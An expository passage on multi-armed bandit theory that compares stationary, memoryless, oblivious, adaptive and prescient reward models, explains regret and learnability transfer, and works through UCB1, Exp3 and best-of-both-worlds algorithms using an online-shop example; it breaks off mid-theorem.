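# Stationary, oblivious, adaptive and prescient rewards: when learnability in one setting carries over to another

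## Repeated decisions, rewards and regret

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and collects a reward for it, trying to make the total large. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines must decide which to play with each coin. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the original motivation to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the actions are treatments and each patient's outcome informs which treatment the doctor should give the next patient. Many modern applications are on the web, such as choosing which advertisement to display, which headline to run or what price to ask.

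Many theorems in this field guarantee that a certain algorithm earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned, provided that the rewards arise in a certain way. Rewards can follow a law that never changes, change on a timetable, react to the learner's earlier choices, or depend on situations that have yet to occur. A guarantee that holds in one of these cases may fail in another.

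### One customer at a time

*Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) illustrates the game with an online store that recommends products. In a small version of this example, the store sells a kettle and a lamp and has room on its front page to recommend one of them. Each customer is one round.

1. A customer arrives, and the shop sees some information about her, say whether she is new or returning. This information is the *context*. Many bandit problems have no context and start at the next step.
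2. The shop recommends a product. Its choice is the *action*, or *arm*, after the slot machines.
3. The customer buys or leaves, and the shop receives a *reward*: 1 for a sale, 0 for none. The theory usually allows any number between 0 and 1.

Each round has a list of rewards, one for each product the shop could recommend, such as what the kettle would have earned from this customer and what the lamp would have earned. Under *bandit feedback* the shop sees only the reward for the product it recommended, while under *full information* it sees the whole list after the round. A real shop gets bandit feedback, since it can't tell whether a customer who ignored the kettle would have bought the lamp. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives an example of full information, in which an investor puts a dollar into one stock each morning and sees in the evening how every stock has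 moved. Feedback can also fall between the two. For example, a seller who makes a sale at ten dollars can infer that the same customer would have paid nine, but learns nothing about whether they would have paid eleven.

With bandit feedback, the shop must recommend the lamp to find out how well it sells, and it may lose money when a customer would have bought the kettle instead. This is the trade-off between exploration (trying an action to learn about it) and exploitation (choosing the action that looks best so far).

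The learner is a rule that takes the history so far and the current context and returns an action. In most of the theory the rule may be *randomised*, meaning that it returns odds, such as 70% kettle and 30% lamp, and then draws. If the shop uses a deterministic rule instead, anyone who has a copy can run it forward and write down, before the first customer arrives, a schedule on which the product about to go on the front page earns 0 and the other earns 1. The shop then sells nothing over T customers. The two products' rewards on this schedule add up to T, so showing one of them to every customer would have earned at least T/2. The general version, which Slivkins sets as an exercise, defeats every deterministic rule, even with full information. The construction fails against a randomised rule, because whoever writes the schedule may know the odds but cannot know how the draws will fall.

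### Regret over eight customers

Is four sales from eight customers a good result? That depends on what was possible, so the theory measures a learner against a benchmark. The standard benchmark is the best *fixed* action in hindsight: the one product that would have earned the most if the shop had recommended it to everybody. Write rₜ(a) for the reward that action a would have paid in round t, and aₜ for the action the learner chose. The *regret* after T rounds is

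R(T) = max over a of Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ),

where both sums run from t = 1 to T. Here is a run of eight customers, with the full list of rewards laid open.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | new | returning | new | returning | returning | new | returning | new | |
| Kettle's reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Lamp's reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
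| Shop's choice | lamp | kettle | kettle | kettle | lamp | lamp | kettle | kettle | |
| Shop's earnings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The kettle would have earned 5 and the lamp 3. The shop earned 4, so its regret is 5 − 4 = 1, or one eighth of a sale per customer.

Contexts allow a more demanding benchmark, the best policy. A *policy* is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each context, so with two kinds of customer and two products there are four policies. Always recommending the kettle earns 5, and always recommending the lamp earns 3. Recommending the lamp to returning customers and the kettle to new ones earns 6, and the reverse earns 2. The shop made four sales, so its regret against the best policy is 2.

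A stricter benchmark is the best *sequence* of choices, which picks whichever product sells in each round and earns 7 here. A simple case shows that it is too strict. Suppose each customer wants exactly one of the two products, chosen by a fair coin flip. The best sequence makes T sales from T customers, while no learner can expect more than T/2. After 10,000 customers, every learner is about 5,000 sales short of the best sequence. The luckier of the two products, however, will have sold only about 40 more than the expected 5,000, so the regret against the best fixed product is small. (The *pseudo-regret*, which uses the action that is best in expectation, is zero.) *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* therefore treats low regret as unattainable unless the analyst restricts the sequences in the comparison, usually to a single decision for all rounds. *Dynamic regret* relaxes this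 restriction by letting the benchmark change its action from round to round.

Regret can be negative. A shop that recommended the lamp in rounds 2 and 5 and the kettle otherwise would have made seven sales, two more than the best fixed product. The shop cannot compute its regret, because under bandit feedback it sees only eight of the sixteen rewards in the table. It knows that it made four sales but not that the kettle would have made five. A bound on regret comes from a proof about the algorithm, and *Online Learning* (2019) stresses that the bound holds without the algorithm needing access to the benchmark or its own regret.

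### When regret grows slowly enough

The goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning that R(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round, R(T)/T, tends to zero or below as T grows. A regret of √T qualifies. It is 10 sales after 100 customers, or a tenth of a sale per customer, and 1,000 sales after a million customers, or a thousandth of a sale per customer. A regret of T/10 does not qualify, because the shop keeps losing a tenth of a sale per customer however large T gets.

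Whether a simple method passes this test can depend on feedback alone. "Follow the leader" means choosing whichever action has the best average so far. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) reports that when rewards follow one unchanging law, this method's regret stays below a fixed bound under full information but grows linearly under bandit feedback. For example, suppose the shop's customers buy the kettle with probability 0.6 and the lamp with probability 0.4, and the shop tries each product once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the kettle fails on its trial and the lamp succeeds. The kettle's average then stays at zero and the lamp's stays above zero, so the shop never recommends the kettle again and loses an expected 0.2 sales per customer. Averaged over all outcomes of the two trials, the loss is at least 0.032 sales per customer, and it never shrinks. With full information, the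 shop would keep updating the kettle's average and eventually correct the mistake.

### What "learnable" means

Learnability is defined for a set of permitted reward mechanisms, where a mechanism is the rule that generates each round's rewards. Researchers usually call the mechanism the *adversary*, though it need not be hostile. An algorithm's worst-case regret is its expected regret after T rounds against the worst mechanism in the set. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) defines a problem as learnable if some algorithm keeps this worst-case regret sublinear in T.

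Learnability requires a single algorithm that does well against every permitted mechanism. If it were enough for each mechanism to have some algorithm that does well against it, the requirement would be almost trivial, because for any schedule of rewards written in advance, always recommending the product that turns out best on that schedule gives zero regret. To show that a problem is *not* learnable, it is enough to find, for each algorithm, one permitted mechanism that causes it linear regret, and that mechanism may be tailored to the algorithm.

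Hanneke and Wang's definition takes the worst case over mechanisms separately at each T, so a single rate of decline must hold for all of them. Blanchard and colleagues require average regret to vanish with probability one against each permitted mechanism, but this may take far longer for some mechanisms than for others. Their benchmark is much stronger, though, because it includes every measurable policy, which in practice means every rule from contexts to actions that anyone could write down.

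### Possibility, speed and meaning

Three things can change when we extend a result from one kind of reward to another, and it helps to consider each separately.

Learning is possible with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, as Hanneke and Wang recall. They also give a simple case where it is impossible. Suppose the shop stocks infinitely many products, only one of which sells, and one product's failure to sell gives no hint about which other product will. However the shop chooses what to put on its front page, some product has almost no chance of ever appearing there, and that product may be the one that sells. Learning can also fail because of the contexts. If no customer ever resembles an earlier one and the benchmark includes every policy, past sales carry no information about the next sale. Blanchard and colleagues note that learning can then fail even with full information and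 no noise.

Two algorithms can both learn and still differ greatly in regret. Slivkins analyzes a method called Explore-first, for rewards that follow an unchanging law. The shop recommends each of its two products N times and then stays with the better seller. It loses at most N sales during the tests. After N trials each average is off by roughly √(log T / N), so if the shop settles on the wrong product, that product cannot be worse by much more than this, and the total loss afterwards is at most about T√(log T / N). A larger N increases the loss from testing and reduces the loss from choosing wrongly. The two balance when N is near T^(2/3), which is also the order of the regret, up to a logarithmic factor. If the shop instead alternates the products only until the data clearly separate them, and then drops the worse one, its regret falls to the order of √(T log T). Ignoring the logarithms,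 with a million customers the first method loses about 10,000 sales and the second about 1,000.

Suppose customers talk, and whenever the shop recommends the lamp, the next customer buys nothing, whatever she sees. A shop that always recommends the lamp sells nothing after the first round, yet its regret is at most 1, because the kettle would have sold nothing in those later rounds either. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses an algorithm of this kind to argue that low regret need not mean good choices, since the algorithm's choices make the other options do badly too. The paper's alternative, *policy regret*, compares the shop's sales with what it would have sold if it had recommended the kettle from the start and customers had reacted to those recommendations instead.

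### What the rewards may depend on

All three answers depend on what researchers call the adversary's knowledge. A reward mechanism is a rule, and the adversary's knowledge is the set of facts that the rule may take as inputs.

With a million customers and 10,000 trials of each product, Explore-first has modest regret if the rewards come from the same distribution throughout. But suppose the lamp sells to everyone during the tests and to nobody afterwards, while the kettle does the opposite. The shop makes 10,000 sales during the tests, settles on the lamp and never sells anything again. Offering only the kettle would have made 980,000 sales, so the regret is 970,000. Whether each product sells in a given round depends only on the round number, not on anything the shop did earlier.

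The shop could draw the length of its test period at random, and a timetable written in advance would then often miss the moment of the switch. A mechanism with access to the shop's past recommendations could wait until the shop had stopped trying the kettle, so it would not miss the switch for long. If the mechanism also had access to the current recommendation before setting the rewards, it could always set the reward to 0 for the recommended product and 1 for the other, which would defeat randomised rules as well as deterministic ones. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi exclude this by having the learner and the adversary choose simultaneously in each round.

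Each additional input enlarges the set of permitted mechanisms, and a single algorithm has to succeed against all of them. An algorithm that achieves sublinear regret on the larger set therefore also achieves it on the smaller one. The converse does not follow from the definitions, because an algorithm that succeeds on the smaller set may fail on the larger one, where another algorithm may or may not succeed.

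## The reward models and how they are ordered

The reward models differ only in the inputs that the reward mechanism may use. In Blanchard and colleagues' setting, a random process that neither the learner nor the mechanism can influence produces the contexts X₁, X₂, …. In round t, the learner sees Xₜ, picks an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. Each model specifies the inputs on which the probability distribution of rₜ is conditioned.

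### Five laws for one shop

Under *stationary* rewards, rₜ follows a distribution P(r | aₜ, Xₜ) that depends only on the current action and context and never changes. Given the actions and contexts, the rewards are independent of each other. In the shop, a new customer might buy the kettle with probability 0.6 and the lamp with probability 0.3, and a returning customer with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. These four probabilities stay the same over time.

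*Memoryless* rewards follow Pₜ(r | aₜ, Xₜ). The only addition is the subscript t, which lets the four numbers differ in every round, although the rewards stay independent. For example, returning customers might buy the lamp with probability 0.8 from customer 5,000 onwards, when the evenings get dark.

The distribution of an *oblivious* reward, Pₜ(r | aₜ, X₁, …, Xₜ), may also depend on the contexts of all earlier visitors, but not on what the shop showed them. For example, ten new customers in a row might mean that a magazine has praised the kettle, which then sells to each of the next hundred visitors with probability 0.9.

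*Adaptive* rewards follow Pₜ(r | a₁, …, aₜ, X₁, …, Xₜ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁), so their distribution can depend on the learner's earlier actions. Slivkins gives the example of a discount on a new product. Many people buy it, grow to like it and tell others, so later customers will pay the full price. In the shop, each lamp sold might raise the next customers' chance of buying a lamp by a tenth of a percentage point.

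*Prescient* rewards follow Pₜ(r | aₜ, X₁, X₂, …), so they can depend on the whole sequence of contexts, including those after round t, but not on the learner's past actions. For instance, the kettle might sell to a customer exactly when the next customer is a returning one. This could happen in a simulation if a tester uses the full list of visitors to decide what each of them will buy.

The current action aₜ appears in all five laws only to select an entry from the round's list of rewards, so its presence does not give the mechanism the unfair advantage of seeing the recommendation before setting the rewards. In this notation, a mechanism that gives a reward of 0 for whatever the shop recommends has to give 0 for every product. The shop then has no regret, since no other product would have earned anything.

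The models restrict what a reward mechanism may depend on, but not how it uses those inputs, as long as rewards stay between 0 and 1. For example, a memoryless law may change once a year or with every customer. Limits on how fast rewards drift and restrictions to a reward class are separate assumptions.

### Rival names

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, point out that "stationary" means different things in probability theory and bandit research. In probability theory, a process is stationary if any stretch of it has the same distribution wherever the stretch begins. One of their examples is a news site with 25 slots, where fresh articles replace old ones at random times and each new article's click rate is drawn from a fixed population. The click rates form a stationary process in this sense, but bandit researchers call the site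 nonstationary because a slot's click rate can change from one day to the next.

The word "memory" can also mislead. Arora and colleagues classify opponents by how many of the learner's past actions they respond to. An oblivious opponent has memory 0, a general adaptive one has unlimited memory, and opponents with limited memory lie in between. An oblivious mechanism has memory 0 in this sense, but it can still depend on every past customer.

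Another name, "restless", goes back to Peter Whittle. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) quotes his description of objects that keep changing state even when nobody operates them.

All five models may use the current action and context. The table shows what else each may use.

| Model | Round number | Past contexts | Past actions and rewards | Future contexts | Other names |
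|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | no | no | no | no | stochastic in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi; IID in Slivkins |
| Memoryless | yes | no | no | no | a special case of "nonstationary" or "restless" in Liu and colleagues |
| Oblivious | yes | yes | no | no | 0-memory-bounded in Arora and colleagues |
| Adaptive | yes | yes | yes | no | online in Blanchard and colleagues; non-oblivious in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi |
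| Prescient | yes | yes | no | yes | |

### Cases near the boundaries

Suppose nature fixes a seasonal schedule in advance, in which the lamp sells to every customer in winter and to nobody in summer, and the kettle does the reverse. The law depends on the round number, so the mechanism is memoryless but not stationary. If the shop counts the season as part of the context, however, one unchanging law covers every round and the same mechanism is stationary. Min and Russo often prefer this second description for predictable differences such as night and day.

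The benchmark depends on the description. With 500 winter customers and 500 summer customers, the best single product sells 500 times, while a policy that can see the season sells 1,000 times. A shop with 500 sales has no regret under the first description and a regret of 500 under the second, although the customers are the same.

Sometimes the description is ambiguous even without contexts. Suppose the kettle sells with probability 0.8, while a fair coin toss before each customer arrives determines whether she will buy the lamp if she sees it. The rewards could be called nonstationary, because the lamp's mean reward jumps between 1 and 0, or stationary, because the lamp sells with probability 0.5 in every round, independently. Liu and colleagues use a bandit of this form to show that the usual definition of nonstationarity, a reward distribution that changes over time, allows both answers.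 Blanchard and colleagues require only that *some* fixed law fit the rewards for them to be stationary. The lamp meets this definition because selling with probability 0.5 independently in each round is such a law.

Liu and colleagues fix this with a definition that doesn't use reward laws. A bandit is stationary if, for any list of actions (say kettle, lamp, lamp), the joint distribution of the resulting rewards is the same whichever distinct rounds you take them in. The lamp passes this test, but the news site fails because two successive clicks on a slot usually concern the same article and two clicks a month apart do not. The test also ignores differences that no learner could detect. For example, if a single coin decides both products' sales in even rounds and each product has its own coin in odd rounds, a shop that sees one reward per round can never notice the difference.

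The news site does not fit the memoryless model either, because the model requires independent rewards and an article's unknown click rate makes neighbouring rewards dependent. The site matches what Slivkins calls a randomised oblivious adversary, which draws a whole table of rewards from some distribution before round 1 and does not change it afterwards. A deterministic oblivious adversary chooses a single table instead. This difference does not affect worst-case guarantees. A bound on expected regret that holds for every fixed table also holds for every random one, because expected regret on a random table is an average of the expected regrets on the possible tables and cannot exceed the largest of them.

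Now suppose the shop changes its front page once a week, and a competitor discounts whatever the shop featured the week before, which halves that product's sales. If each week is a round, this week's law depends on aₜ₋₁, so the mechanism is adaptive, with a memory of only one round. A switching cost, which Arora and colleagues give as a natural example, also needs only one round of memory. The shop would face such a cost if it paid a fee to redesign the page whenever the featured product changed.

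If the shop's rule is deterministic, however, anyone could list the competitor's discounts before the year begins. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi therefore observe that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive opponents is meaningful only when the learner randomises.

In the hardest case, the reward depends on how often a customer has visited. For example, she may be more likely to buy the kettle on her fifth visit than on her first.

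- If the shop's screen shows her number of earlier visits, that number is part of the context. One law covers every round, and the rewards are stationary.
- If the screen shows only her account number, the law has to count how often that number has appeared among the past contexts. The rewards are oblivious.
- If the shop serves the same subscribers in the same order every month, the round number alone determines the count. The rewards are memoryless.

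If a customer's response depends on how often the shop has shown her the kettle, the rewards are adaptive because they depend on the shop's past actions. The Markovian bandit is a well-studied related model in which each action has a state that changes only when the learner picks that action. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi treat it separately because researchers typically assume that how the states change is known, so the remaining problem is computational.

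Recommendations may also affect whether she comes back. Slivkins mentions a news site whose selection of articles attracts some readers and repels others. Past actions then influence future contexts, which none of the five models permits. Min and Russo likewise assume, in their example of a website that chooses advertisements for its visitors, that advertising decisions cannot influence future contexts. One way to fit the news site into the adaptive model is to leave information about readers out of the context and let past selections affect later rewards instead. This weakens the benchmark, because policies can no longer distinguish between readers.

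### The transfer rule

Fix the feedback, the process that generates the contexts, and the benchmark. For an algorithm A and a mechanism m, let R(A, m, T) be the expected regret after T rounds. For a set M of mechanisms, let R(A, M, T) be the worst case, meaning the supremum of R(A, m, T) over all m in M. If N is a set that contains M, then for every A and every T

R(A, M, T) ≤ R(A, N, T),

because the supremum on the right runs over every mechanism in M and possibly others.

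A guarantee for a set of mechanisms therefore also holds for every subset. An algorithm that loses at most 2,000 sales in a million rounds against every adaptive mechanism also loses at most 2,000 against any seasonal schedule. A better bound may be possible for the smaller set.

Impossibility carries over in the opposite direction, from M to N. If every algorithm has linear worst-case regret on M, then every algorithm has at least that much on N. In the earlier example of a shop with infinitely many products, only one of which ever sells, the mechanism is stationary because the same product sells in every round. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against all such mechanisms, so none can guarantee it in any of the other four models.

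The same rule covers *universal consistency*, the requirement in Blanchard and colleagues that average regret against every policy vanish under each mechanism, because whatever holds for every mechanism in N holds for every mechanism in M. They write C with a subscript for the set of context processes under which some learning rule is universally consistent, and they record that

C(adaptive) ⊆ C(oblivious) ⊆ C(memoryless) ⊆ C(stationary).

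The order is reversed because a learner that faces more reward mechanisms can succeed under fewer context processes. If a proof shows that the sets at the two ends of this chain are equal, the two sets in the middle must equal them too.

All of this holds only if the benchmark stays fixed. Even within a single model, a bound on pseudo-regret is not a bound on regret, as the example of customers choosing by coin flip showed. The feedback can change from bandit to full information, because, as Arora and colleagues note, a bandit algorithm can ignore the extra rewards it sees.

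Blanchard and colleagues call a learning rule *optimistically universal* if it succeeds under every context process for which any learning rule can succeed. Allowing more reward mechanisms makes learning harder under each context process, but it may also reduce the number of processes under which the rule has to succeed. A proof that no optimistically universal rule exists for memoryless rewards therefore does not automatically cover adaptive ones. The paper's proof does cover them, because the context processes it uses are learnable even under adaptive rewards.

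### Where the order forks

Stationary mechanisms are a special case of memoryless ones, which are a special case of oblivious ones. In each case, the larger model lets rewards depend on an input that the smaller one excludes. The adaptive and prescient models both extend the oblivious model. Adaptive rewards can also depend on the learner's past actions and rewards, while prescient rewards can also depend on future contexts, so neither model contains the other.

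Suppose a fair coin decides whether each customer is new or returning, and a prescient mechanism makes the kettle sell exactly when the next customer is returning. An adaptive law uses only the history and fresh randomness, both independent of the next coin toss, so its rewards would match the next customer only half the time. Conversely, suppose nobody buys in the round after the shop recommends the lamp, everyone buys in the round after it recommends the kettle, and the shop chooses between them by tossing its own coin. These rewards are adaptive, but a prescient law would match them only half the time because the complete list of customers is independent of the shop's coin.

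Blanchard and colleagues call adaptive rewards the strongest model they consider, but their definitions do not place adaptive rewards above prescient ones. Their chain of inclusions has four members and omits prescient rewards, although the definition just before it lists them among the models. The transfer rule therefore does not extend guarantees against adaptive mechanisms to prescient ones, so results for prescient rewards need their own proof.

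Rewards can depend on future contexts without anyone foreseeing them, because a hidden cause can affect both. Suppose a cold spell that the shop's data do not record raises kettle sales today and brings in new customers tomorrow. A kettle sale today then helps predict tomorrow's context, even given everything the shop has seen so far. A prescient law can express this link, but an adaptive law with fresh randomness rules it out. The assumption in Min and Russo's advertising example also rules it out, because under that assumption the contexts reveal nothing about the parameters that govern the click rates.

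The ordering no longer forks when contexts are absent or deterministic. The whole sequence X₁, X₂, … is then a constant that the mechanism may build into its law before round 1, so a prescient law can vary only with the round number and the action, just like an oblivious or memoryless law. Random tables that are dependent across rounds add nothing to the worst case, by the averaging argument above. A bandit problem without contexts therefore has three models to compare: stationary, oblivious and adaptive, each contained in the next.

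## Few actions: from stationary to adversarial rewards

With finitely many actions and no contexts, a learner can achieve sublinear regret in all three remaining models (stationary, oblivious and adaptive). Learnability therefore carries over, but the algorithms and the fastest learning speed do not. The standard method for stationary rewards can lose half a sale per customer on a schedule that alternates between two products. The standard method for arbitrary schedules avoids this loss, but it learns more slowly than necessary when the rewards are stationary. Since 2012, researchers have looked for single algorithms that do well in both cases.

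### UCB1: a bonus for rarely tried actions

Follow the leader fails under stationary rewards because it can drop the better product after one unlucky trial. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) addressed this with UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), which adds a bonus to each product's average. The bonus is larger for products that the shop has tried less often.

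1. The shop recommends each product once.
2. Before each later customer t, it computes an index for every product a: the average reward of a so far, plus √(2 ln t / nₐ), where nₐ is the number of times it has recommended a.
3. It recommends the product with the highest index, using a fixed rule for ties, and then updates that product's average and count.

Suppose after 1,000 customers the shop has shown the kettle 900 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the lamp 100 times, with an average reward of 0.4. The kettle's bonus is 0.12, so its index is 0.72. The lamp's bonus is 0.37, so its index is 0.77 and the shop shows the lamp next. Each time the shop shows the lamp, the lamp's bonus shrinks. The bonus of a product that isn't shown grows with ln t, so the shop always returns to it eventually, but at longer and longer intervals.

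Write Δₐ for the *gap* of action a, meaning the difference between the best action's mean reward and the mean reward of a. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound for a family of such rules, and for UCB1's bonus it becomes

pseudo-regret ≤ Σ (8 ln T / Δₐ + 2),

where the sum runs over the actions with a positive gap.

The proof is short. Let the kettle sell with probability 0.6 and the lamp with probability 0.4, so that the gap is 0.2. The shop can recommend the lamp in round t only if at least one of the following is true:

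- the kettle's index is no higher than its true mean of 0.6;
- the lamp's average exceeds its true mean by more than its bonus;
- the lamp's bonus is still above 0.1, half the gap.

If all three are false, the lamp's index is at most 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is less than the kettle's. The first two events each have probability at most 1/t³, so over all rounds they add only a constant to the bound. The third is false once the shop has shown the lamp 8 ln T / Δ² times, which is about 2,760 times for a million customers. Each showing loses 0.2 sales on average, and the whole bound is 555 lost sales for a million customers and only 1,107 for a trillion.

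The bound is on pseudo-regret. Regret against the product that turns out best in hindsight also includes random fluctuation of order √T, which no algorithm can remove.

Logarithmic growth is also the best possible for a fixed problem. A 1985 theorem of Lai and Robbins applies to every algorithm whose number of inferior choices grows more slowly than any positive power of T on all stationary problems with 0–1 rewards. For the kettle and the lamp, such an algorithm's pseudo-regret must in the long run be at least about 2.5 ln T. UCB1 guarantees at most about 40 ln T, and later refinements closed most of that difference.

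### A timetable that defeats UCB1

UCB1 is deterministic, and an opponent can run a copy of any deterministic rule in advance and write a schedule that assigns reward 0 to the product the rule will recommend next and 1 to the other. The shop then sells nothing, and its regret is at least T/2. With K products, the opponent can assign reward 1 to every product except the one the shop is about to recommend. The products' total rewards then sum to (K − 1)T, so the best product has a total reward of at least (1 − 1/K)T.

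Suppose the shop uses UCB1 to choose between the kettle and the lamp, with ties going to the kettle. It shows the kettle, then the lamp, and neither sells. Their averages and bonuses are now equal, so the shop shows the kettle again. When that fails too, the lamp has the larger bonus and is shown next. UCB1 keeps alternating as long as nothing sells, so the opponent's schedule has the lamp sell in odd rounds and the kettle in even rounds. Customers who happened to want a lamp and a kettle in turn would produce the same schedule without any opponent. Showing the same product every round would sell to half of them, while UCB1 sells to none.

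These rewards depend only on the round number, so they are memoryless. UCB1's guarantee therefore fails in the first setting beyond stationary rewards. Changing the bonus cannot restore the guarantee, because the argument applies to every deterministic rule.

### Exp3: estimating every action from random choices

*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards. Its algorithm is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a version that counts losses instead of rewards, where a loss is 1 minus the reward, so a missed sale is a loss of 1. The shop keeps an estimate L(a) of each product's total loss and starts with an equal probability of choosing each product. Each round has three steps.

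1. Draw a product from the current probabilities and recommend it.
2. Divide the observed loss by the probability with which the shop chose that product, and add the result to the product's estimated total. Add nothing to the other totals.
3. Give each product a new probability proportional to exp(−η L(a)), where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

The division in step 2 is *importance weighting*. Suppose the shop shows the lamp with probability 0.3 to a customer who would not buy it. With probability 0.3 it adds 1/0.3, or about 3.33, to the lamp's total, and with probability 0.7 it adds nothing. The average addition is 0.3 × 1/0.3 = 1, which is the lamp's loss. The estimates are therefore correct on average for every product, including those the shop rarely shows, without any assumption about how the rewards arise.

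Step 3 turns the estimates into odds. For two products and a million customers, the recommended learning rate is about 0.00083. If the kettle's estimated loss is 3,000 and the lamp's is 4,000, the odds are e^0.83 to 1 in favor of the kettle, so its probability is about 70% and the lamp's is about 30%.

The bound on pseudo-regret has two parts,

ηKT/2 + ln K / η.

The first part comes from noise in the estimates. Dividing by small probabilities produces occasional large values, and a high learning rate makes the shop overreact to them. The second part comes from starting with equal odds, because a low learning rate makes the shop slow to move away from them. The two parts are equal at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), where their sum is √(2KT ln K). For the shop, each part is about 833 sales and the bound is 1,665. This bound holds on every schedule. An oblivious opponent's rewards do not respond to the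 draws, so the bound also applies to expected regret against such an opponent.

An opponent who knows Exp3's odds but not its draws can hurt the shop only by placing rewards on the product that the shop is unlikely to show. The other product's estimated total loss then rises, so Exp3 becomes more likely to show the neglected product and the opponent's strategy stops working. On the alternating schedule, where UCB1 sells nothing to a million customers, Exp3 makes at least 498,335 sales on average.

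Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, also keeps expected regret at order √(KT ln K) against adaptive opponents. Stationary, oblivious and adaptive rewards are therefore all learnable when the number of actions is finite.

This protection slows learning when the rewards are stationary. The original Exp3 and Exp3.P recommend a uniformly random product in a small share of rounds. For two products and a million customers, Exp3.P does so in about 0.12% of rounds, and this share falls only in proportion to 1/√T. If the gap is 0.2, the resulting lamp recommendations lose about 124 sales over a million rounds and about 124,000 over a trillion. UCB1's bound on all its lost sales over a trillion rounds is 1,107.

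### The worst stationary problem

No algorithm can improve much on Exp3's bound, even if the rewards are known to be stationary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every algorithm and every T, there is a stationary problem with K actions on which the algorithm's pseudo-regret is at least √(KT)/20.

In the proof, every product sells with probability 1/2 except one, which sells with probability 1/2 + √(K/T). With two products and a million customers, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5014. The shop shows at least one product no more than T/K times. An average over T/K trials fluctuates by about √(K/T), as much as the difference between the two probabilities, so the shop cannot tell whether this product is the special one. If the shop misses the special product, it loses √(K/T) expected sales per customer, or √(KT) in total.

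UCB1's logarithmic bound is consistent with this because it describes a *fixed* problem as T grows, while the lower bound uses problems whose gap shrinks as T increases. The table shows the guarantees for two products and a million customers at different gaps.

| Gap | Largest possible loss (gap × T) | UCB1's bound | Exp3's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 555 | 1,665 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 2,212 | 1,665 |
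| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,054 | 1,665 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 110,526 | 1,665 |

When the gap is large, UCB1 finds the better product quickly. When it is tiny, UCB1's bound is useless, but choosing the wrong product hardly matters. The hardest gaps are in between, near 0.01, where UCB1's guarantee is about 10,500 sales. In general, its worst case over all gaps is of order √(KT ln T). Exp3's guarantee is better there, although it assumes nothing about the rewards. (These are upper limits from proofs, and the actual losses may be much smaller.)

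The transfer rule extends the lower bound of order √(KT) to oblivious and adaptive opponents. Audibert and Bubeck found an algorithm that matches this order against oblivious opponents, removing the ln K from Exp3's bound. The best achievable worst-case regret is therefore the same for stationary and oblivious rewards, up to a constant factor. The only risk in using an algorithm for arbitrary schedules on stationary rewards is missing the much lower regret that is possible when the gap is not small.

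### Testing whether the rewards are stationary

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could achieve both regret rates without knowing which kind of rewards it faces. The natural plan is to assume stationary rewards, keep testing the assumption, and switch to a version of Exp3 if a test fails. This is hard because logarithmic regret allows only a few recommendations of the inferior product, so the shop has little data to tell whether that product has improved.

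Their algorithm, SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal), follows this plan. With two products, it has three phases.

1. **Exploration.** The shop recommends a random product in each round until the estimated averages differ by more than a constant times log T / √t. Call the length of this phase τ, and suppose the kettle is ahead.
2. **Exploitation.** In round t, the shop shows the lamp with probability τ/(2t) and the kettle otherwise. After each customer it checks that the estimated difference is still roughly what it was at the end of exploration. It also computes two averages for each product, a plain one over the rounds in which it showed the product and an importance-weighted one over all rounds, and checks that they agree.
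3. **Adversarial phase.** If any check fails, the shop switches permanently to Exp3.P.

When rewards are stationary, both averages estimate the same mean. If the lamp's sales change over time, the two can estimate different values, because the plain average gives too much weight to the early rounds, when the shop showed the lamp often.

Under stationary rewards, exploration ends when log T / √τ is comparable to the gap Δ, so τ is of order (log T / Δ)². The algorithm then recommends the lamp about (τ/2) ln(T/τ) more times, and each recommendation adds Δ to the regret. The total regret is of order log³ T / Δ. The full version of SAO, for K actions, reduces this to (K/Δ) log² T log K. Against adversaries, including adaptive ones, its expected regret is of order √(KT) log^(3/2) T log K. Bubeck and Slivkins presented SAO as a proof of concept, not as a practical algorithm.

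### Where the two speeds conflict

SAO's regret on stationary rewards has a log² T factor, while UCB1's has log T. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, showed that whether an algorithm can avoid the extra logarithm depends on the kind of regret it must control against adversaries.

Their theorem concerns any algorithm whose pseudo-regret is at most C(log T)^β, for some β below 2, on every stationary problem with two actions and a gap of 1/8. Choose any α below 1 and any ε above 0. For all sufficiently large T:

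- some *oblivious* opponent causes a regret of at least T^α/8 − 4√(T log T) with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T²;
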